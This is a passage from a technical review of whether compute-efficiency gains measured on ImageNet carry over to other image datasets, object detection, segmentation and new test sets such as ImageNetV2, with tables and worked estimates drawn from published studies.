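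How well ImageNet gains transfer may depend on where a dataset's images come from. Fang and colleagues compared the features a network computes for each dataset and found that purpose-collected datasets were further from ImageNet than datasets of web images. They suggest that a large enough network trained on enough web data will learn to handle nearly any other web dataset, because the target is a sample of what it has already seen. The same can't be assumed for microscope images or retinal scans. Transfer to another dataset also differs from testing on new photographs of the ImageNet classes, where gains usually do carry over.

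On the purpose-collected datasets, the large step from AlexNet to VGG, a 2014 network, improved performance, but most later steps did not. This mildly supports the 44-fold figure, because its target, AlexNet's accuracy, is in the range where ImageNet accuracy still tracked performance on practical tasks. But Fang and colleagues tested only fully trained networks, not ones stopped as early as EfficientNet-b0 was for that figure.

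The purpose-collected datasets also have something in common that ImageNet accuracy doesn't capture. For every dataset except EuroSAT, a network's average score on the other five significantly improved predictions of its score on that dataset, even after accounting for ImageNet accuracy. A benchmark built from such tasks would probably rank networks differently than ImageNet does.

### Training from scratch on specialised images

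Tuggener and colleagues trained 500 architectures from scratch, which tests more cleanly whether designs transfer because no weights are reused. The architectures' rank correlations with ImageNet averaged 0.19 over the eight datasets. The last column of the table shows the same comparison using a reduced version of ImageNet with about as many classes as the target dataset.

| Dataset | Classes | Rank correlation with ImageNet | With reduced ImageNet |
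|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

The number of classes explains these results better than whether the pictures came from the web or were collected for a purpose. The insect pictures come from a museum collection and match ImageNet best, while CIFAR-10 consists of web photographs and has a slightly negative correlation. When Tuggener and colleagues cut ImageNet to two randomly chosen classes, the ranking of architectures became almost unrelated to the ranking on the full 1,000. Matching the number of classes raised the average correlation from 0.19 to about 0.5.

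Depth seems to be part of the reason. The best networks for ImageNet had at least ten blocks of layers in total, while the best networks for power lines, natural scenes and CIFAR-100 had fewer than ten. So a designer who optimises for 1,000 classes will tend to choose networks that are too deep for a task with two classes.

The negative correlations probably overstate the problem for most users. Unlike these 500 networks, the 16 in the 2018 comparison varied widely in size, from 2.2 million to 84.7 million parameters, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The 500 networks were also trained briefly and with basic methods, for ten epochs on ImageNet and 20 to 30 on the other datasets. Still, efficiency comparisons are largely between networks that use similar amounts of compute, and for those networks the ImageNet ranking often predicted performance on other datasets poorly.

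*CheXtransfer* (Ke, Ellsworth et al., 2021) found a similar result on a much larger medical dataset. It trained 16 convolutional networks on CheXpert, which has 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, and scored each network by its average AUC over six labels, such as fluid around the lungs. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average AUC was 0.08 without pretraining and 0.06 with it, and neither differed significantly from zero.

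The two numbers are nearly the same but mean different things. With pretraining, all 16 networks scored between 0.853 and 0.866, and the margin of error for a single network was about as wide as that whole range, so there was hardly any ranking to predict. Without pretraining, the networks did differ, with scores from 0.814 for MobileNetV2 to 0.866 for Inception v3. The number of parameters predicted these scores well (a rank correlation of 0.79), but ImageNet accuracy did not.

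Ke and colleagues noticed that EfficientNet, MobileNet and MNASNet, which all came at least partly from automated searches for ImageNet performance, tended to score lower than the older ResNet and DenseNet families. They suggest that the search had overfitted to ImageNet. This matters for the 44-fold figure because EfficientNet-B0 set it. Without pretraining, EfficientNet-B0 scored about 0.836 on the X-rays, against 0.850 for ResNet-101. ImageNet weights raised EfficientNet-B0's score by 0.023, compared with an average of about 0.015 across all 16 networks, and closed most of the gap.

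Ke and colleagues also cut the last blocks off four pretrained networks, which made the networks 3.25 times smaller on average without a significant loss in AUC. ImageNet networks therefore do a good deal of unnecessary computation for this task, and a developer could have removed it without waiting for a better ImageNet design.

### Ecology and satellite images with current models

Most of these networks are now old. Current models are often vision transformers pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images, with captions or without any labels, and researchers usually measure their ImageNet accuracy with a linear probe. This is not from-scratch accuracy, but people still use it to compare models.

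*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 such models on nine ecology tasks, including identifying species in camera-trap pictures and telling individual beluga whales apart. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in average ecology score. The rank correlation was 0.55 over all the models and 0.42 among those above 75% on ImageNet. DINOv2 and AIMv2 both scored 86.7% on ImageNet, but on the ecology tasks DINOv2 averaged 41.7 and AIMv2 36.9. BioCLIP 2, which specialises in biology, also averaged 41.7, with an ImageNet accuracy of 80.0%.

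Stevens estimates that in about 30% of pairs above the 75% mark, the model with the better ImageNet score does worse on ecology. This is probably too low, because he calculated it as half of one minus the correlation, which is correct for a different rank statistic, Kendall's tau. For roughly normal scores, his rank correlation of 0.42 implies that about 36% of pairs are in the wrong order. The 95% interval for the correlation is also wide, from 0.15 to 0.65.

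Models have improved more on satellite images than EuroSAT alone suggests. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, ran 100 models through the same test procedure. On six classification datasets, using only red, green and blue light, ResNet-50 averaged 71.1 and DINOv3, a general model trained on web images, averaged 76.8. The gain was only 1.2 points on a version of EuroSAT, compared with 6.9 on RESISC45, a set of aerial scenes, and 10.6 on So2Sat, a dataset for classifying urban areas. The small gain on EuroSAT reflects how easy the dataset is more than a general failure of newer models on satellite images.

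The five best models, though, scored within 1.2 points of each other, and Lehmann and colleagues found that the choice of test procedure often made a larger difference. Normalizing input images with the model's own pretraining statistics, instead of the target dataset's, raised scores by 1.8 points on average.

Specialised pretraining does not reliably help either. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar, 2026) compared five satellite models with general models of the same design and training method. Satellite pretraining significantly helped in three pairs and hurt in two. The largest loss was for DINOv3, whose satellite version trailed the web version by up to 22.5 points with a linear probe.

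The same satellite version of DINOv3 ranked fourth of 100 in the comparison by Lehmann and colleagues. It scored 91.7% on RESISC45 in that comparison but 79.7% in the test by Agrawal and colleagues, who trained on only 10% of the labels and fixed the strength of the probe's regularisation. Lehmann and colleagues tuned the regularisation for every model and found that fixing it could lower scores by up to 7.8 points. The 12-point gap between the two RESISC45 scores is larger than most of the gains that researchers attribute to newer architectures, so small differences between published transfer scores deserve little weight.

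In *Landsat-Bench*, Corley, Sharma and Crasto (2025) found that models pretrained on Landsat satellite images were 4 percentage points more accurate than ImageNet-pretrained models on a Landsat version of EuroSAT.

### Few labels and medical images

Better pretraining on the same ImageNet pictures can still improve transfer, especially when the target task has few labels. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) compares models after fine-tuning on a handful of examples per class. Among models pretrained only on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 averaged 68.9% over ten datasets, while MAE, a larger vision transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, averaged 77.4%. The gain was 13.4 points on plant diseases and 14.5 on fungi, but only 0.6 on aircraft, well within the margin of error. The plant result contrasts with the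 flat line for cassava leaves, where the networks had 17,118 training pictures. Fine-tuning can make up for weaker features when there are thousands of labels, but not when there are only a few.

In medicine, current models' results still vary by type of image. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) reports that DINOv3 beat a model trained on medical images on one of two chest X-ray datasets and came close on the other, but did far worse than specialised pathology models on microscope slides of tissue. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) attributes such uneven results to a mismatch between the pretraining objective and the medical task. Where the match was closer, pretraining improved results more and fine-tuning converged faster, so the match affects both accuracy and compute.

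Newer models can also need more compute per image to show their advantage. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares ImageNet pretraining with DINOv2 and DINOv3 on six datasets of adult chest X-rays. At 224 × 224 pixels, DINOv3 beat ImageNet pretraining on all six but had no consistent lead over the older DINOv2. Its lead over DINOv2 emerged at 512 × 512, which requires processing about five times as many pixels per X-ray, in both training and use.

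## Transfer to object detection and segmentation

A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, while an object detector has to find every object of the kinds it knows, draw a box around each one and name it. Segmentation assigns individual pixels to objects or categories. Developers of these systems have long started from networks trained on ImageNet, so some efficiency gains on ImageNet carry over, but a large share of a detector's compute goes into steps that an ImageNet run doesn't include.

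### How a detector works and how researchers score it

Most detectors have a backbone and a head. The backbone is a classification network without its final layer, and it turns the image into a grid of features. The head uses those features to predict boxes and labels. Many detectors also have a feature pyramid network (FPN) between the two, which combines coarse and fine grids so that the detector can find both large and small objects.

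Faster R-CNN, a widely copied design from 2015, uses a small network to propose a few hundred regions that might contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. Mask R-CNN adds a branch that marks the pixels belonging to each object, a task known as instance segmentation. Single-stage detectors such as SSD and RetinaNet skip the proposals and predict boxes and labels directly from a grid of image features.

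Detectors need large input images because small objects disappear at low resolution. An ImageNet classifier typically processes 224 × 224 pixels (about 50,000), while a common setting for detectors is 800 × 1333 (about 1.07 million). A convolutional backbone's operations grow in proportion to the number of pixels, so the same backbone performs about 21 times as many operations per image in the detector.

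The standard dataset is COCO, with about 118,000 training photographs, 80 kinds of object and around seven objects per picture. Its score is average precision (AP), which depends on how well predicted boxes overlap the true ones. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If both boxes are 100 × 100 pixels and the predicted one lies 20 pixels to the right of the true one, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

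To compute AP, the scoring program ranks a detector's predictions by confidence and goes down the list. At each point it calculates the precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of true objects found so far). AP is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. COCO then averages the result over its 80 classes and over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The shifted box above counts as correct at only four of the ten thresholds. AP therefore rewards exact location, and ImageNet's labels contain no information about location.

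### Better classifiers in early detectors

*Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (Huang, Rathod et al., 2016) combined three kinds of detector, built on one software platform, with six ImageNet networks as backbones. The networks' top-1 accuracy ranged from 71.0% to 80.4%. Detectors with more accurate backbones generally had higher AP. This was clear for Faster R-CNN and for R-FCN, a related two-stage design, but SSD's AP depended much less on the backbone's accuracy.

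Other design choices had effects at least as large as a few points of ImageNet accuracy. Halving the width and height of the input lowered AP by 16% on average and running time by 27%. In Faster R-CNN, cutting the number of proposed regions from 300 to 50 kept 96% of the AP and made the detector three times as fast. This speedup has no counterpart on ImageNet, where models don't propose regions. Huang and colleagues timed only trained detectors and did not compare the resources needed to train them.

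The same detectors also show that a saving in operations can carry over unevenly to detection. In *MobileNets* (2017), the MobileNet network comes close to the ImageNet accuracy of the older VGG-16 (70.6% against 71.5%) with 27 times fewer operations per image. The table compares COCO detectors that use each network as the backbone.

| Detector | Shorter side of input (pixels) | AP with VGG | AP with MobileNet | Reduction in operations per image |
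|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 300 | 21.1 | 19.3 | 29-fold |
| Faster R-CNN | 300 | 22.9 | 16.4 | 2.6-fold |
| Faster R-CNN | 600 | 25.7 | 19.8 | 4.9-fold |

With SSD, MobileNet's full reduction in computation carried over, and AP fell by 1.8 points. With Faster R-CNN, most of the reduction disappeared, and AP fell by about six points. The reduction was smaller because Faster R-CNN's second stage runs part of the network once for each of 300 regions, which leaves the backbone as a small part of the total computation. Quadrupling the number of input pixels raised MobileNet's total only from 25.2 to 30.5 billion operations, which implies that the per-region stage accounted for more than 90% of the work at the lower resolution.

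### Pretraining speeds up training

Until 2018, nearly all detectors started from ImageNet weights, and many researchers assumed that this was necessary. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested the assumption in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* by training Mask R-CNN on COCO from random weights. Their only changes were to train for longer and to replace standard batch normalisation, which works badly when only a few large images fit on each GPU. They measured training length in multiples of a 1× schedule, which is 90,000 steps of 16 images, or about 12 passes through COCO. The table gives the box AP.

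| Backbone | Starting weights | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× | 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
| ResNet-101 | Random | 38.2 | 41.0 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 41.8 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 41.9 | 42.2 |

On the 2× schedule, then typical for fine-tuning, the detector with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 scored 3.5 points higher than the one trained from scratch. On the 6× schedule, the detector trained from scratch scored 41.3 and the pretrained one 41.1. Pretraining sped up training but did not improve the final result. At the strict IoU threshold of 0.75, the detectors trained from scratch scored about a point higher with both backbones, probably because a network learns little about exact position from classification.

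At their best schedules, ResNet-101 beat ResNet-50 on COCO by 1.4 points from scratch and by 1.2 points with ImageNet pretraining. So a design that ImageNet researchers had found useful also helped on COCO, even without ImageNet weights.

A detector trained from scratch matches one that starts from ImageNet weights only when there is enough labelled data. With 10,000 COCO images, the two scored about the same, at 25.9 and 26.0. With 3,500 images, the detector trained from scratch scored 9.3 against 16.0, and with 1,000 it scored 3.5 against 9.9. It also scored lower on PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with fewer objects per image, at 77.6 against 82.7. Many practical projects have only a few thousand labelled images, and for them ImageNet weights still raise accuracy.

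### What cheaper pretraining would save

He and colleagues also compared how much data the two routes consume, and their figures allow a rough estimate of how far a saving on ImageNet would lower the cost of a detector. They assumed 100 passes through ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels:

*1.28 million images × 100 × 50,176 pixels ≈ 6.4 trillion pixels*

Fine-tuning on the 2× schedule takes about 24 passes through COCO at 800 × 1333:

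*118,287 images × 24 × 1,066,400 pixels ≈ 3.0 trillion pixels*

The total is about 9.5 trillion. If the ImageNet stage shrank 44-fold and nothing else changed, it would fall to 0.15 trillion and the total to 3.2 trillion, about a threefold reduction. Even removing pretraining entirely would reduce the total only 3.1-fold, because the COCO stage would remain. If ten detectors shared one pretraining run, and a tenth of that run plus its own fine-tuning were attributed to each, the 44-fold cut would reduce the total per detector by a factor of only 1.2.

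| Route to a ResNet-50 detector | ImageNet pixels (trillions) | COCO pixels (trillions) | Total (trillions) | Box AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, then 2× schedule | 6.4 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 40.3 |
| From scratch, 4× schedule | 0 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 40.6 |
| From scratch, 6× schedule | 0 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 41.3 |
| Pretraining 44 times cheaper, then 2× schedule | 0.15 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 40.3 at best |

A developer who had to do the pretraining would have done better to train from scratch, which on the 4× schedule reached a slightly higher AP with about a third fewer pixels than pretraining and fine-tuning together. If pretraining took 44 times less compute, pretraining and fine-tuning would instead take about half as much compute as the 4× schedule from scratch. Efficiency on ImageNet therefore affects which route takes less compute, as well as how much compute it takes.

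Pixel count is a fair proxy for the backbone's compute, but the feature pyramid and heads add operations only in the COCO stage, so the actual compute saving would be less than threefold. However, a backbone that uses fewer operations per image also reduces compute in the COCO stage. EfficientNet-b0's 44-fold gain includes a 2.0-fold cut in operations per image. If the backbone accounted for all of a detector's operations, this cut would also halve those in the COCO stage and bring the total saving to 5.7-fold.

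The threefold estimate also assumes that a backbone trained only to AlexNet's accuracy is as good a starting point as a ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs, which is doubtful. With the 10-fold saving published for ResNet-50's level of accuracy, training the detector would take 2.6 times less compute. This is close to threefold because the COCO stage accounts for most of the remaining compute in both cases.

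### Self-training and frozen backbones

In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (2020), Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues at Google looked for better ways to use ImageNet in detection. They used RetinaNet with an EfficientNet-B7 backbone. On the full COCO dataset, ImageNet weights raised AP by 0.3 with weak augmentation but lowered it by 1.0 with the strongest augmentation.

Their alternative was self-training. They trained a detector on COCO, used it to draw boxes on ImageNet images while ignoring ImageNet's labels, and trained a new detector on both datasets. The table compares the starting points at different amounts of labelled COCO data, all with the strongest augmentation.

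| Starting point | 20% of COCO | 50% of COCO | All of COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 30.7 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| ImageNet weights (84.5% top-1) | 33.3 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Better weights (86.9% top-1) | 35.9 | 39.9 | 43.8 |
| Random weights with self-training | 34.1 | 41.4 | 45.6 |

The second and third rows use the same architecture, so they show how much a higher ImageNet score helps on COCO when only the pretrained weights differ. The weights that scored 2.4 points higher on ImageNet gave 2.6 more AP with a fifth of the COCO labels but only 0.5 more with all of them, and with all the labels both sets of weights did worse than random initialization. The better weights were also trained on 300 million extra unlabelled images, which the rules of the ImageNet efficiency measure don't allow.

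The detector still benefited from ImageNet's images, but pretraining on the class labels prepared it poorly for detection. Zoph and colleagues suspect that good classification features may discard information about position. They also trained jointly on ImageNet classification and COCO detection. With 20% of the COCO labels, this raised AP by 2.9 after 19 passes through ImageNet, while ordinary pretraining raised it by 2.6 after 350. A benchmark that only measures how soon a network classifies ImageNet correctly doesn't capture this kind of reduction in training.

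Self-training takes more compute than fine-tuning a pretrained model, and in these experiments starting from pretrained weights sped up training by 1.3 to 8 times.

Vasconcelos, Birodkar and Dumoulin (2022) argued in *Proper Reuse of Image Classification Features Improves Object Detection* that fine-tuning was the problem, because the backbone drifts away from its good initial features over a long schedule. They froze the backbone at its ImageNet weights and trained only the rest of the detector.

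The effect of freezing the backbone depended on the size of the rest of the detector. With a ResNet-101 backbone and a plain FPN, freezing cut AP from 48.6 to 42.1. With NAS-FPN, a larger feature network found by automated search, the frozen backbone matched the fine-tuned one (49.1 against 49.0). With extra detection stages added, the frozen backbone was 0.8 AP ahead. On LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 categories, many of them rare, freezing an EfficientNet-B7 backbone helped the rare categories most.

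A frozen backbone still runs a forward pass on every image but needs no backward pass, so freezing removes up to two-thirds of the backbone's share of the detector's training compute. Pretraining then makes up a larger part of the total compute, and the same saving on ImageNet reduces that total by a larger percentage.

Measurements inside the networks support the idea that fine-tuning loses some of what a network learned in pretraining. In *Understanding the Effects of Pre-Training for Object Detectors via Eigenspectrum*, Shinya, Simo-Serra and Suzuki counted how many independent dimensions each layer's features effectively used. Detectors trained from ImageNet weights and from scratch reached similar accuracy, but their upper layers ended up quite different. In the pretrained detector, some upper layers lost much of their dimensionality within the first 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The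 lower layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges, were similar in both detectors.

### Compute savings measured on detectors

Nearly all published compute savings for detectors are for running a trained model. *MnasNet* (2018) roughly matched the AP of the standard SSD300 detector (23.0 against 23.2) with 42 times fewer operations per image. That figure is close to the 44-fold reduction in ImageNet training compute only by coincidence, since it covers a single pass through the model and includes savings from a lighter SSD head.

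*EfficientDet* (Tan, Pang and Le, 2019) started with a RetinaNet detector and changed one part at a time to separate the backbone's contribution from the rest.

| Backbone and feature network | AP | Billion operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with FPN | 37.0 | 97 |
| EfficientNet-B3 with FPN | 40.3 | 75 |
| EfficientNet-B3 with BiFPN | 44.4 | 24 |

EfficientDet's own feature network, BiFPN, passes information both up and down the pyramid and learns how much weight to give each input. The better ImageNet backbone raised AP by 3.3 points and cut operations by a factor of 1.3. BiFPN raised AP by another 4.1 points and cut operations by a further factor of 3.1. Most of the reduction in operations therefore came from a part that an ImageNet classifier doesn't have. The same would probably be true of any detector whose backbone already needed few operations.

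Across the EfficientDet family, Tan and colleagues reported 13 to 42 times fewer operations per image than earlier detectors with similar or lower AP. The speedup on real hardware was smaller, at up to 4.1 times on a GPU and 10.8 times on a CPU.

The saving in training compute was smaller still, and there may have been none. EfficientDet's smaller models trained for 300 epochs. Detectron2, the software library behind several of the older detectors in the comparison, trained its models for 12 epochs by default and 110 at most. EfficientDet-D2 uses 15 times fewer operations per image than a Mask R-CNN from that library with about the same AP (43.5 against 42.9). If the Mask R-CNN needed 110 epochs, training EfficientDet-D2 for 300 would take about a fifth of the compute, but if the Mask R-CNN needed only 12, EfficientDet-D2 would take more compute to train. Tan and colleagues found that longer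 training was especially important for their detectors, perhaps because the models are small.

Newer ImageNet networks needed fewer epochs than AlexNet, but detectors were trained for more epochs over these years because stronger augmentation and smaller models made long schedules worthwhile. EfficientDet's smallest model processes about 9.3 trillion COCO pixels during training, three times as many as the fine-tuning run in the pixel example. Developers were willing to use more training compute to get a detector that was more accurate or needed less compute to run, so the fall in ImageNet training compute doesn't reliably indicate how much compute detectors take to train.

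### Rankings across tasks

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri et al., 2023) is the largest comparison of backbones on several tasks. It covers more than 1,500 training runs with publicly available models, on classification, detection, instance segmentation, image retrieval and tests on unfamiliar kinds of data. To compare scores in different units, it measures each in standard deviations above or below the average backbone. The rank correlation between pairs of tasks was typically above 0.8, so a backbone that did well on one task usually did well on the others.

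That is good evidence for the mildest of the three claims, that better models are better across tasks. But the backbones differed greatly in size and in the amount of data they were trained on, so the high correlation is weak evidence about efficiency, as it was in the earlier comparisons of classifiers.

Their comparison of three very small backbones, all pretrained on ImageNet with labels, bears more directly on efficiency. EfficientNet-B0, the last record holder in the 44-fold trend, was best at classification. ResNet-18, a 2015 design, was worst at classification but best at both detection and instance segmentation, with EfficientNet-B0 second. These rankings ignore compute, and ResNet-18 uses several times as many operations per image, so EfficientNet-B0 may still be the better choice for a phone. But although EfficientNet-B0 easily reached ResNet-18's score on ImageNet, it did not on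 the other two tasks. If the target were ResNet-18's AP, the measured saving from EfficientNet-B0 would be zero, at least under this training recipe.

Three networks are a small sample, and apart from the image generator Stable Diffusion, Goldblum and colleagues tested nothing larger than ConvNeXt-Base, a mid-sized convolutional network. They also excluded very long training schedules. They expected that transformers, which gained more from added size and data, might overtake convolutional networks at larger scales.

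### Semantic segmentation and current backbones

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel a category, such as road or sky, without separating individual objects. Accuracy is usually measured by mean intersection over union (mIoU). A category's intersection over union is the number of pixels assigned to it in both the prediction and the true labels, divided by the number assigned to it in either. The mIoU is the average over categories.

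Segmentation datasets are often small because labelling every pixel by hand is slow, so pretraining matters more than on COCO. PASCAL VOC's standard training set for segmentation has about 1,500 images. On it, Zoph and colleagues scored 41.5 mIoU without pretraining and 85.2 with an EfficientNet-B7 that started from their better pretrained weights. A modified EfficientDet scored 81.7 mIoU on PASCAL VOC, against 80.0 for DeepLabV3+, an established segmentation network, and used 9.8 times fewer operations per image. That comparison also combines a new backbone with a new feature network.

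ImageNet weights are still a common starting point, and *Backbone Matters* (2026), a comparison of segmentation networks on driving scenes, describes pretrained backbones as standard practice. Better designs pretrained only on ImageNet also still improve segmentation results. *ViT-5* (2026) compares an updated vision transformer with the older DeiT III on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, using the same number of ImageNet pretraining epochs and identical segmentation settings. The new design scored 47.5, 49.1 and 52.0 mIoU at three sizes, against 45.2, 48.0 and 49.3 for DeiT III. It therefore improved quality with similar training compute, and the gains carried over to segmentation without any redesign for the task.

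*VisionHOPE* (2026) reports that its ImageNet-pretrained backbones had the best or joint-best box and mask AP on COCO at all three sizes tested, against about a dozen recent rivals. However, the main comparison used Mask R-CNN on the 1× schedule, which is half as long as the shortest that He and colleagues tried. ImageNet weights give a large head start on a schedule that short, so part of any lead may reflect how quickly a backbone adapts, and the lead could shrink with longer training.

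The pretraining method now seems to matter more for segmentation than the ImageNet score does. *LUMA* (2026) tested backbones from 11 pretraining schemes with the same segmentation recipe and plotted the results against ImageNet linear-probe accuracy. EVA-02, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images, had the highest ADE20K score of the large models, 59.1 mIoU, despite middling ImageNet accuracy. DeiT III, which learned from ImageNet-style labels, had a linear-probe accuracy of 81.8%, higher than that of CLIP, which was trained on captioned web images. But DeiT III's segmentation scores were about 8 points below the trend. That shortfall is about three times ViT-5's largest gain over DeiT III from improving the architecture.

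*LUMA*'s explanation is that training with class labels or captions rewards a network for summarising the whole picture, so the features for each small patch can lose information about what is where. Methods that make a network predict missing patches, or match its features across different views of a picture, preserve more of that local detail. Web-pretrained models such as DINOv3, which performed best on street scenes in the study, benefit from such training as well as from their much larger datasets.

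A test of local features may therefore predict segmentation results better than ImageNet accuracy does. *SOCO* (2026) measures how well a model's features match corresponding parts of different objects, such as the wheels of two different cars. Across 37 models, this score correlated more strongly than nearest-neighbour ImageNet accuracy with results on tasks that need pixel-level or geometric detail. The same was true among the 17 models whose pretraining targeted local features, so the stronger correlation was not only due to differences between those models and the rest.

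## Accuracy on new test images and shifted data

Fine-tuning a classifier or training a detector takes additional compute, so any reduction in ImageNet training compute becomes a smaller fraction of the total. Testing a trained ImageNet classifier on new images requires no further training, so the full reduction carries over if the networks rank in the same order of accuracy on those images. Researchers have tested classifiers on photographs chosen to match ImageNet's as closely as possible, and on images that differ deliberately, such as sketches, video frames and household objects from around the world. A difference between training and test data is called a distribution shift.

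### A second ImageNet test set

By 2019 researchers had compared models on the same 50,000 validation images for years, and might have been choosing designs that happened to suit them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a new test set, ImageNetV2, with the original procedure. They collected photographs uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, which supplied much of ImageNet, and paid workers on Mechanical Turk to identify those that showed each class. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, ten per class.

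Every model scored lower on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The table gives each model's top-1 accuracy and its rank among all models tested.

| Model | Original images | New images | Drop | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-Large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
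| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 11.9 | 23 | 24 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (older, not a neural network) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

The ranking barely changed, and a straight line describes the relation well:

*new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2*

The slope is above 1 (95% interval 1.07 to 1.19), so each point gained on the original images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. Between AlexNet and PNASNet-Large, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the original images and 28.2 on the new ones. If developers had been fitting their designs to the original validation images, later models should have gained less on the new images. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a penalty that is the same for every model, but it would not change the models' ranking.

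### Why every model scored lower

The size of the drop depended on how Recht and colleagues chose the images. For each image, they recorded the share of workers who had selected it as an example of its class. They then made three versions of the test set from the same pool, all with correct labels. In the version described above, the average share was 0.73, close to ImageNet's, and accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. When they kept only images with a share of at least 0.7, it fell by 3.2 points. When they took the ten most-selected images in each class, it rose by 2.1 points. The 14-point difference between the first and last versions is about as wide as the spread among all the convolutional networks after AlexNet in their comparison.

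Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the workers' votes. Only about ten workers judged each picture. Suppose seven of ten select a photograph from the raw Flickr pool, where many pictures are poor examples of their class. Some of those votes were probably luck, and a larger group would select it less often. An ImageNet picture with the same vote has already passed one round of screening, so a larger group would probably select it more often than the Flickr photograph. Matching the two by their votes therefore pairs a harder Flickr photograph with an easier ImageNet one.

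When Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers, an average of 85.2% agreed with the label for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for bias in how ImageNetV2 was matched to ImageNet, the accuracy drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6 (± 1.5). Most of the drop came from slightly harder pictures. For efficiency, the size of the drop matters much less than the fact that models kept their ranking.

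### Label errors and the ceiling

ImageNet's original labels also contain mistakes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes ReaL, a new set of validation labels that removes more than half of them. Accuracy gains on the original labels still came with gains on ReaL, but this relationship had weakened over time.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set using seven trained annotators, who could consult suggestions from several AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that a third of the images show objects from more than one class. Earlier relabelling efforts had put the share of multi-class images between 11.0% and 21.6%. These estimates differ partly because they depend on how hard the annotators look.

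Of the 50,000 images, 1,886 show nothing from any ImageNet class, and Volkov and colleagues leave these out when they score models. The original label is wrong for 4,150 of the remaining 48,114. As a rough estimate, a classifier that always gave a correct answer could match the original label on at most 91.4% of those 48,114 images.

EVA-02, the strongest model they tested, matched the original label on 91.3% of the images, partly by repeating labeling mistakes. It matched about 43,940 original labels, but gave an acceptable answer on about 42,570 of the images whose original label is sound. At least 1,370 or so of the matches must therefore be on the 4,150 images with wrong labels. That means EVA-02 repeated the wrong label on at least a third of those images, about as often as it gave a right one. This is probably because ImageNet's training labels contain the same systematic mistakes,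 and a network can learn them.

The corrected labels raised EVA-02's score by 0.05 points, and no supervised model gained more than 1.2. GPT-5.4 and two other general-purpose models that take both text and images gained between 5.1 and 6.1 points. The original labels thus understate the accuracy of models that did not learn the quirks of ImageNet's labeling.

AlexNet's 56.5% top-1 accuracy is far below this ceiling, so label errors probably have little effect on the 44-fold figure. They matter more for targets near the frontier. For example, Erdil and Besiroglu report a very short halving time at 88% accuracy, where part of any gain may come from fitting faulty labels better.

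### Effective robustness

A model can do better on shifted images simply because it is a better classifier. To separate this from any special ability to cope with the shift, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as the accuracy a model has beyond what its standard accuracy predicts:

*ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)*

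Here *acc₁* is accuracy on the standard test set, *acc₂* is accuracy on the shifted one, and *β* is the prediction. They obtain *β* by fitting a line to ordinary ImageNet models after converting both accuracies to logits, the scale that Kornblith and colleagues used:

*logit(β(x)) = w × logit(x) + b*

Real fits use dozens of models, but two from the ImageNetV2 table can illustrate the method. AlexNet's accuracies of 56.5% and 44.0% become logits of 0.261 and −0.241, and PNASNet-Large's 82.9% and 72.2% become 1.579 and 0.954. The line through these two points has *w* = 0.908 and *b* = −0.479.

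ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on ImageNet, a logit of 1.283. The line predicts a logit of 0.686 on ImageNetV2, or 66.5%. The network scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.5 points, which is close to zero.

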